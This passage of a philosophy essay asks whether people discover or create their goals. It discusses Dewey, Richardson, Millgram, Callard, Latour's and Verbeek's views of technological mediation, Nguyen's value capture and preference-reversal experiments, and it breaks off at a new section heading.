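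Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, thinks that Dewey struggled with the role of final ends for most of his career and never resolved the problem, partly because of Dewey's philosophical prejudices. Richardson thinks a pragmatist can resolve it. He also points out that deliberating in context does not rule out a fixed set of human goods, because each end-in-view could be a version of one of those goods, adapted to the circumstances. The mariner's choice of port, for example, might express a lasting concern for his crew.

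The mariner's choice also shows that escaping the trouble is not a sufficient standard for choosing a goal. Any of the three ports might get him out of the storm, so to choose between them he has to care about something else, such as money or his crew's families. Dewey can say that these concerns come from the rest of the mariner's life. Welchman stresses that a person's "present situation" includes all her current projects, even long-term ones such as a career or bringing up children. This answers the worry that Dewey's agents would drift from one nuisance to the next, but it leaves open what the mariner should do when his concern for his crew conflicts with his concern for money.

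Dewey comes close to naming an ultimate end when he writes in *Aims in Education* that "the object and reward of learning is continued capacity for growth". He could reply that growth is not a fixed end, because it does not specify what anyone should grow into, but for the same reason it would not help the mariner much.

Richardson's case is stronger for final ends than for ultimate ones, which people value solely for their own sake. The mariner must value something for its own sake, but he may also value it for what it leads to. He might love his crew's company and also sail better when they are content. Dewey can accept such final ends, which may have formed during earlier voyages. But Dewey still needs to explain how to reason about them when they conflict, as Richardson tries to do with his theory of specification.

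### What Dewey's examples establish

Dewey's examples clearly show people learning about means. The villagers who find a better way to roast pork already wanted the pork and valued their houses. The walker who finds a log was already going to the lake. Using the log is a new end-in-view, but a person can adopt one without acquiring a new final end.

None of the examples establishes that people discover preferences they already had. The boy in Lamb's story seems to do so when he finds out that he likes roast pork, but before he tasted it he had only a palate that would respond well to it. Whether having such a palate counts as already having the preference is part of the dispute.

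Refinement fits the suit buyer well. If his habits left open how much style matters in an interview suit, then any weight he gives it goes beyond what he wanted before. This is plausible, but Dewey's buyer is imaginary, so the example illustrates refinement without showing that any actual buyer's priorities were open in this way.

The archery targets suggest that people can form new goals by using tools, since no one could have wanted to hit a target with an arrow before arrows existed. But the first archers may have had an older wish, for food or for mastery, that archery satisfied. The man who keeps dressing well after he gets the job is a better example, because he no longer has his original reason for caring about style. But he too may have always liked fine clothes and been unable to afford them. To rule this out, we would need to know what he wanted before he bought the suit, and we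 cannot learn that from an invented example. Donald Schön later looked for better evidence in the work of real practitioners.

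## The view that people deliberate about ends, not only means

Several philosophers after Dewey have tried to show how people can reason about what to aim at as well as how to achieve it. The title of Aurel Kolnai's 1962 essay, "Deliberation Is of Ends", contradicts Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means. David Wiggins defends a similar view in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975), although he thinks Aristotle would have agreed with it.

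### Ends too vague to have means

Someone who wants a good holiday has to decide whether that means a week asleep on a beach or a week looking at churches before she can look for the best way to get one, because the flights and hotels that suit one do not suit the other. Wiggins thinks much practical reasoning is like this. A school-leaver who wants a satisfying profession has to work out what would count as one and be within her reach. Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, takes from Kolnai the example of a good constitution for a state. Delegates who all want one have to settle how much power a majority should have over a minority before they can compare voting systems.

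People can take some steps toward an end while it is still vague. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, points out that a man who wants an entertaining evening may know that he must finish his work in the afternoon, whether the evening turns out to be exciting or relaxing. The holidaymaker can likewise save money and ask for the week off before she decides what kind of holiday she wants. Wiggins's point therefore applies only to means that suit some versions of an end and not others. These still include most of what the holidaymaker will spend her money on.

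### Richardson's definition and a funeral speech

Richardson's definition of specification, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), has four conditions:

1. The two ends or norms are of the same kind, so a duty can specify another duty but not a permission.
2. Anything that satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one, if we read both as holding without exception.
3. The new end adds something of substance, such as how, when, where or for whom to pursue the old one.
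4. Whatever it adds is relevant to the old end.

Suppose a woman has to speak at her grandfather's funeral and wants to honour him. Her first draft goes through his career at a shipyard. Reading it aloud, she notices that it is accurate but could be about any of his colleagues. She writes another draft, which she prefers, about his terrible jokes and the soup he made on Sundays. Her end is now to honour him by telling people what he was like at home.

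This meets all four conditions. Both are ends, and any speech that honours him by describing his home life honours him. The new end specifies how she will honour him, and that affects whether she succeeds. "To make the mourners cry" would fail the second condition, since she could do that with a story that shames him. "To honour him in a speech typed on blue paper" would fail the fourth, since the colour of the paper doesn't affect whether she honours him.

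The first draft served as a trial specification. Writing it let her judge what honouring him through his career would amount to before she committed to it. But the same draft can fit several ends. The second draft would suit her whether she wanted to describe his home life or to make people laugh. To find out which she wants, she might write a version without the jokes and see whether she still likes it.

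Callard notes that people who specify an end can often finish doing so before they act. A holidaymaker, for example, can decide on the beach just by thinking about it. This is less likely for a speaker, who may not be able to tell how a speech will sound until she has written one.

If her wish to honour him left open how to do it, she refined that wish by specifying it. But if she would always have disliked a speech about his career and had never thought about it, the draft helped her discover a preference. Richardson's conditions cannot distinguish these cases, because they cover how the new end relates to the old one, not how she got from one to the other. They do exclude some changes. Running a hobby project is not a more specific version of running a company, so Flint refined his goal only if he began with something vaguer.

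### Practical induction

Elijah Millgram thinks that people can learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn from experience what is true. He calls this practical induction, which is also the title of his 1997 book. One of his cases comes from an acquaintance, Michelle, who worked for a company that supplied plants to offices. When a tree lost almost all its leaves, she tried to revive it because a new one would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she found the work thrilling. She concluded that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health, and that her next job would involve caring for them.

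Millgram treats pleasure as a judgement, made during an experience, that something in it is desirable. A person who opens the refrigerator and sees milk judges that milk is there without inferring it from other beliefs. Similarly, Michelle judged that reviving the tree was worthwhile without inferring it from her other desires. Both kinds of judgement can be wrong. Millgram's example is the drug addict, whose pleasure is a poor guide to what is desirable.

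Defenders of fixed goals can say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and learned that tending trees was a means to it. Millgram replies that people who investigate a question usually end up more convinced of something, but they want the truth. Anyone who wanted only to feel convinced could spend his days with persuasive salesmen. Similarly, Michelle used her pleasure as a sign that trees were worth tending, without making pleasure her aim. If she were upset to learn that a colleague had secretly swapped the dying tree for a healthy one, she must have wanted more than the fun she had already had.

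This is a good answer to the claim that she wanted only pleasure, but it does not rule out that she had cared about living things for years without noticing. One success is also weak evidence for such a general liking, because she might enjoy reviving trees but not nursing sick animals, or enjoy only the first rescue.

Displeasure can be evidence too, though people can find it hard to interpret. Millgram describes a dancer he calls Pat, who supported herself by waiting tables in New York. She would start each job with enthusiasm, come to hate it, fight with the boss and get fired. She was crying all the time, and it took her a long while to notice that some parts of her life were going well while others were going very badly. She quit on the first day of a new waitressing job, and now works for an architect and dances in the evenings. Her misery alone could have meant that she should give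 up dancing, so she needed to compare the parts of her life to see which one was causing it.

Practical induction is close to discovery, because on Millgram's view reviving trees would have been desirable for Michelle even if she had never tried it. But she had not wanted to do it before, and Millgram says she acquired new ends, so her case is open to the same dispute as the boy's taste for roast pork in Lamb's story.

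### Aspiration

Agnes Callard is interested in people who, unlike Michelle with trees, set out to value something they value only a little or not yet at all. She calls this aspiration. One of her examples is a student who wants to appreciate classical music. The student pinches herself to stay awake at concerts and promises herself a chocolate bar if she gets to the end of an opera.

In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) says that the student goes to the opera for a proleptic reason, which has two "faces". The proximate face appeals to what the student cares about now, such as chocolate or her teacher's approval. The distal face is the value of music, which she will see fully only if she becomes a music lover. Enjoyment cannot be her reason, because she does not enjoy the opera much, and chocolate cannot be her only reason, because she could eat it at home. Callard adds that someone with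 a proleptic reason knows that her appreciation of the value is defective and feels the need to improve it.

Callard introduces aspiration to escape a dilemma that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they do not follow, they came to her by accident or from outside, and she did not give them to herself. Callard responds that the later self provides the standard. For example, whether a music student is listening well depends on how the music lover she hopes to become would listen. The future does not have to cause the past, because the student's present wishes and her faint sense of the music's value cause her to attend. Her later appreciation determines whether what she is doing now makes sense.

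Callard contrasts this with specification. The man who finishes his work early knows why he is doing it, even if he has not decided how to spend the evening. The student who buys a bus pass to get to her music class cannot fully say why she is taking the class, or therefore why she is buying the pass. She also has to rely on her teacher to judge how she is doing, whereas the speaker at the funeral can decide for herself that her first draft will not do.

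*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have no desire to engage in their pursuits, only an intellectual respect for them. Many music students already enjoy some pieces and want to hear more. Their enjoyment gives them an ordinary reason to continue, and Millgram's account fits them well enough. Proleptic reasons are more useful for explaining why someone persists with a pursuit before they enjoy it.

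It is also hard to explain how aspiration starts. If the student had spent the same years learning to love football, she would later have approved of that too, so her later approval cannot explain why she should choose music. A transformative experience, which changes what a person values, might get her started, but Callard thinks something further has to sustain years of work. Callard's answer is that the student already partly appreciates music. Defenders of fixed goals may say this partial appreciation was the goal all along. But at the start the student has to pinch herself to get through a symphony, and later she is disappointed to miss one. It is hard to believe that she wanted the same thing for its own sake, and wanted it as much, both times.

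Aspiration is therefore the clearest of these ways to acquire a new goal, but it covers only people who are trying to acquire one. The potter came to love throwing bowls without setting out to. Flint's case does not fit either, since he never describes trying to become someone who would prefer a hobby to a company.

### Arbitrary choices and hidden ends

A speech about either the shipyard or the soup could honour the grandfather. The woman's choice of the soup seems arbitrary unless something further favours it. But whatever favours it looks like another end she already had, so a defender of fixed goals can say that she merely applied that end. Kolnai himself was uneasy about specification, and Millgram quotes him as calling it "shot through with arbitrariness".

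Sarah Broadie, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argues that specification cannot be inference, because a vague end does not entail a more definite one. She thinks extra premises do not help. Plain facts, truths of logic and formal statements about the end, such as that a good life lacks nothing, all leave it as vague as before. A premise about what the end consists of would support the conclusion, but someone would first have to establish it.

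Millgram replies to Broadie that people can establish this premise by trying things out. In his example, he wonders whether an evening watching the mime troupe Mummenschanz would be entertaining. A friend has told him that they mime inanimate objects, but that does not settle the question, so he can go and see. If he is entertained, he has the premise that Broadie thought he could not get.

His reply works for the mime troupe, but perhaps because the case does not involve refining an end. If he wanted an entertaining evening and can recognise one when he has it, he has learned that a particular show satisfies an end he already had. The choice would be harder if he enjoyed both the mime and a quiet game of chess, and had to decide which kind of enjoyment he wanted from his free evenings. He could try both and learn that he liked each, but he might still not know which kind he wanted.

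Millgram is more convincing against the suggestion that a hidden end always explains the choice. If a cook wants a blender, then a food processor and finally some expensive spices, a defender of fixed goals has to attribute ever more general ends to her, until only something like happiness fits all three. But the cook cannot look for means to happiness until she has decided what it would consist of, so she faces the same problem as the holidaymaker. However, this argument works only against very general ends. The woman at the funeral might have chosen the soup because she wanted to comfort her grandmother, and that end is specific enough to guide her.

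Richardson's reply to the charge of arbitrariness relies on such ends. In *Practical coherence* (1994), a chapter of his book, he accepts that a few central starting points do not force a conclusion by themselves. But a person's other norms can support a step that does not follow strictly from one norm. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* calls this specification "according to fit". The speaker wants to honour her grandfather, but she also wants to comfort her grandmother, tell the truth and finish within five minutes. The soup story fits all of these aims. The shipyard story is true and short enough, but it leaves her grandmother out. So she has a reason to prefer the soup story, although her wish to honour her grandfather does not entail that choice.

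This largely answers the charge of arbitrariness in easy cases. If two stories about the soup fit equally well, she can pick either, just as she could take either of two trains that arrive at the same time. But suppose her grandfather was cruel at home, so that she cannot both comfort her grandmother and tell the truth about him. She could make her ends coherent by giving up truthfulness on this occasion or by giving up on comfort. This choice matters far more than the choice of train, but coherence cannot settle it unless some further concern supports one side.

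*Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a dissertation, also warns that small changes in circumstances can radically change what is most coherent. Suppose the school-leaver has ten other concerns that matter equally to her. Teaching suits six of them and nursing five, so she decides that a satisfying profession for her is teaching. Then the local school cuts its pay and a hospital opens near her home, so teaching suits five and nursing six. If she always chose the better fit, she would have to start a new course each time the better fit changed. She could decide to switch only when another profession suits at least three more of her concerns, but then she needs a reason for stability that coherence at a single moment does not provide, such as wanting to finish her training.

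Even when coherence favours one choice, a person may not come to want it. Callard argues that a person can judge that she ought to value something, given her other values, without valuing it. The holidaymaker may conclude that a beach would suit her health, her budget and her tired children, and so have a reason to change what she wants, yet still long for the churches. This is less of a problem for the speaker, because she liked the second draft before she had thought about whether it would comfort anyone.

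Richardson can give a different answer to the charge that a further fixed end guides the choice. He can say that no single end has to guide every choice. The speaker's wish to comfort her grandmother helps her specify how to honour her grandfather, but on another day her wish to be truthful may help her specify what comfort requires. In *Ultimate ends*, a later chapter of the same book, he extends this to ultimate ends, which he thinks people can specify and adopt through deliberation. Philosophers often compare this kind of revision to rebuilding a boat at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank but have to stand on the others while they do it. Callard adds that the boat can also change shape, so that a rowboat could gradually become a warship without the sailors ever replacing everything at once.

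Richardson has a good answer to anyone who thinks that some ends must be permanent, but a weaker one to anyone who thinks that the speaker's ends had settled the matter before she began to write. If her other ends and their relative importance favoured the soup, a friend who knew all of them could have told her which speech to give. In that case her choice was not arbitrary, but she only worked out what her goals already implied and did not refine her goal in a way that it left open. If her other ends did not favour either speech, she did refine her goal, but they gave her no reason to refine it in that way.

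Combining Richardson's view with Millgram's suggests a solution. The speaker's other ends may rule out all but two or three speeches. She drafts these, reads them aloud and is unexpectedly moved by one. Her response is a reason to choose that draft, and it was not among the ends she began with. If nothing about her beforehand settled how she would respond, her goal was open until she wrote the drafts. Her response may not be reliable, though. She might like the speech about the soup because she wrote it second, when she was more practised. If she had written the two in the opposite order, she might have chosen the one about her grandfather as a shipbuilder.

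## The view that tools redirect their users' purposes

If the order in which the speaker writes her drafts can affect which one she wants to read out, the tool she writes them with may affect it too. Defenders of technological mediation think tools often change what their users aim at.

Many who hold this view start from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that nothing is a tool by itself. We use a hammer to drive nails, drive nails to fasten boards, and fasten boards to keep out the weather. The chain ends in a way of living, in this case living in houses, which serves no further purpose. *Determining technology* (Swer, 2014) adds Heidegger's point that the better a hammer works, the less its user notices it. So if a tool does affect a carpenter's goals, she may have trouble noticing.

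Heidegger's chain shows that some goals depend on equipment, since nobody could want to be a carpenter in a world without tools. But it does not show that using a hammer changes anyone's goals, because a girl can decide to become a carpenter before she has held a hammer.

### Latour's man with a gun

Latour's *On Technical Mediation* (1994) uses the idea of "translation" to describe what happens when people and artefacts act together. The book version, *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), begins with two slogans. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, which suggests that a gun can turn a good citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association answers that people kill people, which suggests that a gun only speeds up a killing that would have happened anyway.

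Latour imagines an angry man who wants revenge but is too weak to take it, so he picks up a gun. He may return to his original goal and use the gun as a means. He may drift towards the goal that Latour attributes to the gun. Or he may form a new goal that belonged to neither him nor the gun, which Latour thinks is more common. For example, a man who only wanted to injure someone may want to kill them once he is holding a gun.

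Guns do not have goals, and Latour notes that engineers would call a gun's "goal" its function. A gun's function is to kill because people make and use guns for that, so a man who takes on "the gun's goal" is taking on other people's purpose for guns. This also makes the example strange, because if killing is what the gun is for, the man has adopted the gun's goal rather than a third one. Latour also gives no evidence about which outcome is more common.

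A defender of fixed goals can explain the man's behaviour without saying that his wants changed. Suppose injuring his enemy is worth 6 to him and killing his enemy is worth 8. With his bare hands he has a 0.5 chance of injuring his enemy but only a 0.05 chance of killing him, so trying to injure is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 and trying to kill is worth 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. If a gun raises both chances to 0.8, trying to injure is worth 4.8 and trying to kill is worth 6.4. He therefore tries to kill once he has the gun, even though he preferred his enemy's death all along.

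This explanation fails if he wanted only to injure. Suppose his enemy's death is worth −20 to him. Trying to kill with the gun is worth 0.8 × (−20) = −16, so he should aim at a leg or leave the gun at home. If he deliberately kills instead, something has changed what he wants. He probably wanted his enemy dead already if, the day before, he would have been glad to hear that the man had died in a road accident. If the news would have horrified him, he probably did not yet want that, though his anger may have changed his goal more than the gun did.

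He might also intend to injure someone but kill them by mistake. IEET, a technology ethics site, points out that guns make people much more likely to die in a particular way. That is true in all of these cases, so it cannot show that anyone's goal changed.

A gun more plausibly changes its owner's goals through habit. Santa Clara University's *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan* argues that a gun does not compel anyone to kill, but that having one can interact with a person's emotions and values and incline him to act in certain ways. A man who buys a pistol for protection might, after years of carrying it, start looking for confrontations. This new goal would form slowly, whereas Latour's man changes as soon as he holds the gun.

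### Whether every tool changes its user's ends

Latour (2002) later made a stronger claim in *Morality and Technology*, arguing that technologies never truly appear as means. Someone who picks up a hammer sees things to do with it that he had not thought of before. A beginner meets one difficulty after another and loses sight of what he first set out to do. Once he is skilled, he no longer notices these detours and fails to see that "we have changed the end in changing the means". Latour advises anyone who wants to keep his intentions unchanged to avoid all technology.

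This goes too far. In the 1999 chapter, Latour himself allows that people can return to their original goal, and he describes a chimpanzee that sharpens a stick and then uses it to reach a banana. Similarly, someone who borrows a hammer to hang a picture usually hangs it. Latour can say that habit hides the change in her goal from her. But if he always says this, no case can count against his view. The same is true of a defender of fixed goals who is always ready to suppose a hidden goal.

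One of his own examples suggests a more limited claim. His desk has three drawers, and he cannot open one unless the other two are completely shut. He has obeyed this rule twenty times a day for ten years, and it still annoys him. The desk has changed what he does, but it has not made him want to keep the drawers shut.

Another of his examples is the speed bump. According to a FutureLearn course, the bump changes the driver's goal from slowing down for people's safety to slowing down to protect the car's suspension. But the driver presumably cared about his suspension before he reached the bump. He has learned that driving fast here will damage it, which is a fact about means. His reason for slowing down has changed, but neither of the things he cares about is new.

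Rammert (1999), in *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference*, reports Andrew Pickering's more modest idea that experimenters adjust their intentions step by step when objects resist them. This describes Flint's repairs to the wind monitor well, but Nissen's objection to Dewey can also be raised here, because the experimenter may be adjusting her plan and not her goal.

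### Ultrasound and expectant parents

The American philosopher Don Ihde studies how tools affect what people perceive. A blind man with a cane feels the pavement through it and hardly notices the cane. Ihde says such a tool changes experience as well as extending it, since the man can feel where the kerb is but can't use the cane to find out its colour. With other instruments, people have to interpret a picture or a reading. Ihde calls this a hermeneutic relation, from the Greek for interpretation.

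The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extends Ihde's approach to ethics. His main example, in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008), is the scan that lets expectant parents see a fetus. When he wrote, Dutch couples could have two routine scans. The first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks of pregnancy, showed the age of the fetus and the thickness of a fold at its neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, could reveal defects ranging from heart conditions to a cleft lip. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the twenty-fourth week.

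An eleven-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on an ultrasound screen it can look as big as a newborn. It seems to float in space, apart from its mother's body. A scan can also show its sex, so the parents can start calling it by name, and many put the picture in the baby album. Verbeek thinks all this leads them to see the fetus as a person. The scan's measurements also lead them to see it as a patient, with risks that doctors should monitor and perhaps act on.

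He thinks the scan's most important effect is that parents must make a decision. A couple who were expecting a child are now, in his words, "choosing a child". Even refusing a scan is a choice, and a conspicuous one where most couples accept. A couple who want only to know the due date may still find themselves trying to read the practitioner's face.

One decision can also lead to another. The early scan gives only a probability of Down's syndrome, and a couple who want to be certain need amniocentesis, an invasive test that Verbeek says causes a miscarriage about once in 250 times. If 10,000 couples who each had a 1 in 1,000 risk all took the test, it would identify about 10 affected pregnancies and cause about 40 miscarriages, nearly all of unaffected fetuses. Verbeek infers that many parents implicitly care more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the risk of losing a healthy child.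 But they may never have compared the two risks and may have had the test because it was the next step, in which case they didn't have the priority he infers from their choice.

Verbeek also cites a newspaper report that the twenty-week scan appears to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. Even if the scan caused the increase, it may only have given parents information, as borrowing the lenses did for the camera buyer. Some parents may already have been unwilling to continue a pregnancy if the fetus had such a defect.

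Scans can also have the opposite effect, because seeing a fetus can strengthen its parents' attachment to it. Opponents of abortion use scan images in their campaigns, and some laws require a woman to have a scan and see the images before an abortion. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing*, a paper on these laws, argues that they force women to recognise the fetus as a being for whom they are responsible. The laws assume, but do not show, that seeing the fetus changes how a woman acts towards it.

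Attachment to the unborn child is the best candidate for a new goal in Verbeek's example. In a passage that Public Discourse quotes from his book *Moralizing Technology*, he says that ultrasound "fundamentally shaped" how he and his wife experienced their unborn child. Suppose a man feels little about the pregnancy until he sees the scan, and then wants to protect this child for its own sake. A defender of fixed goals may say that he had always wanted to be a good father, but that is not the same as caring about a particular child. He would probably have become attached at birth anyway, so a scan at twenty weeks may only have made this happen about twenty weeks earlier. That still matters if he and his partner have to decide in the meantime whether to continue the pregnancy.

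### Step counters, citations and games

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in how measurements can take over people's values. In *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024), he describes a process with three steps:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of a value, which is usually simplified and often numerical.
3. This version, exactly as she found it, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

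In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen says that the simplified version can come from a technology as well as an institution. One of his examples is a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed that they had not met their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but that the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

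A person can use a step counter without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel good in his body and move comfortably after too much time at a laptop. He sets a daily step target as a means to health because it is easy to follow, but after a few months he asks whether he feels better, and he changes or drops the target if he does not. One way to distinguish him from John and Shelley would be to have them all leave their Fitbits at home. Someone who walks for his health should think an uncounted walk does him as much good as a counted one. If he feels that the walk was wasted, he has probably come to want the steps themselves.

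Capture can also affect how people apply their values without changing how they describe them. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each article by its citation count and write more articles like the ones that did well. She has, at least in practice, replaced her goal rather than refined it. A citation count is more precise than "understanding", but adopting it as the goal fails Richardson's condition that anything that satisfies the new end must also satisfy the old one. A shallow article can attract hundreds of citations, just as someone with an injured knee can damage it further by walking 10,000 steps.

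Nguyen's best evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* started ranking the schools, applicants often read about a school's mission, visited it and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate most of their choices. Many schools also gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, to improve their rank. Nguyen grants that school administrators may have kept their own values and responded only to the threat of losing donations and students.

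Applicants had incentives too, because employers also look at the rankings. Nguyen reports that most applicants nevertheless seemed to care about rank directly. This is better evidence than Latour's gun example, since it concerns real people, but online discussions may not show whether someone wants a high rank for its own sake or for the job it will bring. It would help to know whether applicants still preferred the higher-ranked school when a lower-ranked one offered the same chance of the same job. Many applicants may also have had no settled idea of what they wanted from law school. If so, the rankings would have given them a goal they lacked, which Nguyen also counts as value capture.

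He contrasts value capture with playing games, in which people adopt a goal for a while and then drop it. A mother playing Monopoly with her son tries hard to bankrupt him, but loses interest in his toy money once they put the board away. Trying to bankrupt him serves her wish for an enjoyable evening, though she has to care about winning for the game to be much fun. Games show that people can easily take up goals that artefacts and their rules make possible. John and Shelley, however, did not set their score aside at dinner time. Value capture depends on whether the person's other values can still end the pursuit.

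### Whether artefacts are neutral

Philosophers rarely defend explicitly the idea that technology is morally neutral. Heyndels names Pitt (2014), *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, as one clear exception. On this view, people have values and artefacts do not, so only what someone does with a gun can be good or bad. Critics reply that designers make some artefacts with moral values or immoral purposes in mind. The engineers who designed the speed bump, for example, wanted to protect pedestrians.

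Whether an artefact contains values is a different question from whether using it changes a person's goals. A woman who moves to the Alps may come to love climbing, though a mountain has no designer and no values. But the maker of Latour's desk built a rule into it that Latour never came to want. So Pitt could be right that guns and scanners are neutral even if Latour and Verbeek are right that using these tools changes people's goals.

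A more direct objection is that giving people new options does not change their goals. Someone may order a new dish on the menu without any change in her tastes. This accounts well for the man who already wanted his enemy dead, and for couples who had always wanted to know about a serious illness before the birth, but it does not explain why a man who had wanted only to injure would deliberately kill.

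The objection can also explain why a couple might wish that nobody had offered them a scan. Suppose they value having a child without making a choice at 10, and having a scan at 4. Before scans existed, they got 10. Now their best option is to refuse, but relatives who think this irresponsible reduce its value by 3, so they get 7. They are worse off, although their values have not changed. Verbeek mentions parents who refuse a scan because they do not want to have to decide. Nobody could have had that aim before scans existed, but it may serve the parents' older wish to accept whatever child they have.

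The father's attachment is harder to explain as a response to new options. The scan may give him a decision to make, but it also shows him the child, and he comes to care about it. In the step counter case, Stigler and Becker could say that John and Shelley always enjoyed making measurable progress and walk more because the Fitbit made such progress easier. On that explanation, they would lose interest in walking and go back to the opera if the Fitbit broke and they could not replace it. If they kept refusing operas and counted their steps in their heads, it would be more plausible that they had acquired a new goal.

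### Mediation and determinism

Swer defines technological determinism as the idea that technological development is a key force, or the key force, behind social change. He says hardly anyone has held a stricter version, in which the laws of nature and the present state of technology leave only one possible future for society. Defenders of mediation are usually concerned with how a particular tool affects its users, and they do not think the tool determines what those users will want.

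Verbeek says that couples can use ultrasound only to find out the due date, have their risk estimated but refuse amniocentesis, deliberately take every test, or refuse scans altogether. Latour rejects both the idea that tools are neutral and the idea that nobody can control technology. He claims that tools always change their users' intentions, but his view differs from determinism because he thinks nobody can predict what the new intentions will be. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) likewise argues that a technology's designers and users all have some say in its moral significance.

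The two views predict different results. Suppose 1,000 couples have a detailed scan, 1,000 similar couples do not, and researchers later ask all of them what they want to know before the birth. If the scan determined people's aims, all the couples who had it should give the same answer. If it only influenced them, their answers should vary, but the two groups should still differ on average. For example, 400 couples with a scan might want every available test, compared with 300 of the others. If the groups did not differ at all, the scan would probably have had no effect on this aim. Verbeek does not report such a comparison, though researchers have run similar experiments on writing assistants.

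Verbeek thinks that people are free when they can take a stance towards what influences them, even though they cannot escape all influence. A couple might decide before a scan to ask only about the due date. They would need a reason for not wanting to know more. Verbeek's own examples of parents' reasons include the effects of a child's serious illness on its siblings, and a belief that nobody may end an unborn life. Parents can have these concerns before they see a scan, so his account of freedom depends on goals that the scan did not give them.

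Other technologies may have influenced those goals. Verbeek notes that critics once condemned anaesthesia on moral and religious grounds, whereas most people would now condemn a surgeon who operated without it. Still, the couple can rely on their existing concerns while they question what the scan has led them to want, much as the sailors stand on some planks while they replace others. This is harder for the academic who judges her work by citations. If she wonders whether citations are a good measure of her work, she may consider how successful her career has been, and judge that by her citations too.

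## What choice experiments show about whether preferences are found or made

We can't tell whether the speaker at the funeral found her preference for the soup speech or made it without knowing which speech she would have chosen if she had written the drafts in the other order. She can't go back and do that, but experimenters can get closer to an answer by putting the same choice to one person in two ways, or leading similar people to it by different routes, and comparing the results. They usually study preferences between small things, such as bets, bottles of wine and unpleasant noises.

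### A convergence test

These experiments suggest a test for whether a preference was found or made. If a person settles on the same preference when led by different procedures or in a different order, she probably found it, but if her preference changes, she at least partly made it. The test is close to what psychologists call procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should bring out the same preference, though it is not itself an established test.

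Comparing the answers people reach by different routes is informative only if their preferences are settled, because a tired shopper may answer the same question in two ways without having changed her mind. The routes must also provide the same information, or the person may only have learned more from one of them. People can also agree because of a shared influence, as two pupils may make the same mistake because they had the same teacher.

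### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 for the safer one (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the riskier one (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2). About an hour later, the men imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

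Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. The 173 men chose the safer bet about half the time, but in roughly 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the riskier one. 127 of the men (73%) did so every time they had chosen the safer bet. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they asked a higher price for the safer one only about 6% of the time. Careless errors should be about as common in both directions, so carelessness doesn't explain these reversals. Indifference doesn't either, since the men reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

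Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and do not lower it enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. In another of their experiments, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. Buyers tend to name lower prices, and, consistent with this explanation, the rate of reversals after choosing the safer bet fell to about 51%.

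They also tested 14 men individually, with careful instructions and real winnings of up to $8. When the men chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one about 56% of the time. The experimenters then interviewed 11 of them and tried to talk them out of these reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter showed them how he could take their money. If a man prices the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $4, the experimenter can sell him the riskier bet for $6, exchange it for the safer one, which the man prefers, and buy that back for $4. The man then has no bet and $2 less than he started with, and he should be willing to make the same trades again.

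The last two men refused to change anything and insisted that their answers expressed their true feelings. The nine who gave way might have been returning to a preference they had all along. But the interviewer pressed them harder the longer they resisted, so they may just have wanted to stop arguing.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to make preference reversals disappear. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations that would pose no problem for economic theory, such as weak incentives, indifference, and participants' suspicion that the earlier experimenters, who were psychologists, were deceiving them. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions and let them say they had no preference between the bets. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*,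 Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

The reversals show that choices and prices cannot both accurately reflect a single ranking, though one of them still could. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, attribute the effect mainly to a failure of procedure invariance, especially people overpricing bets that offer a small chance of a large prize. A defender of found preferences can therefore say that the men did prefer the safer bet but priced the bets badly.

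### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

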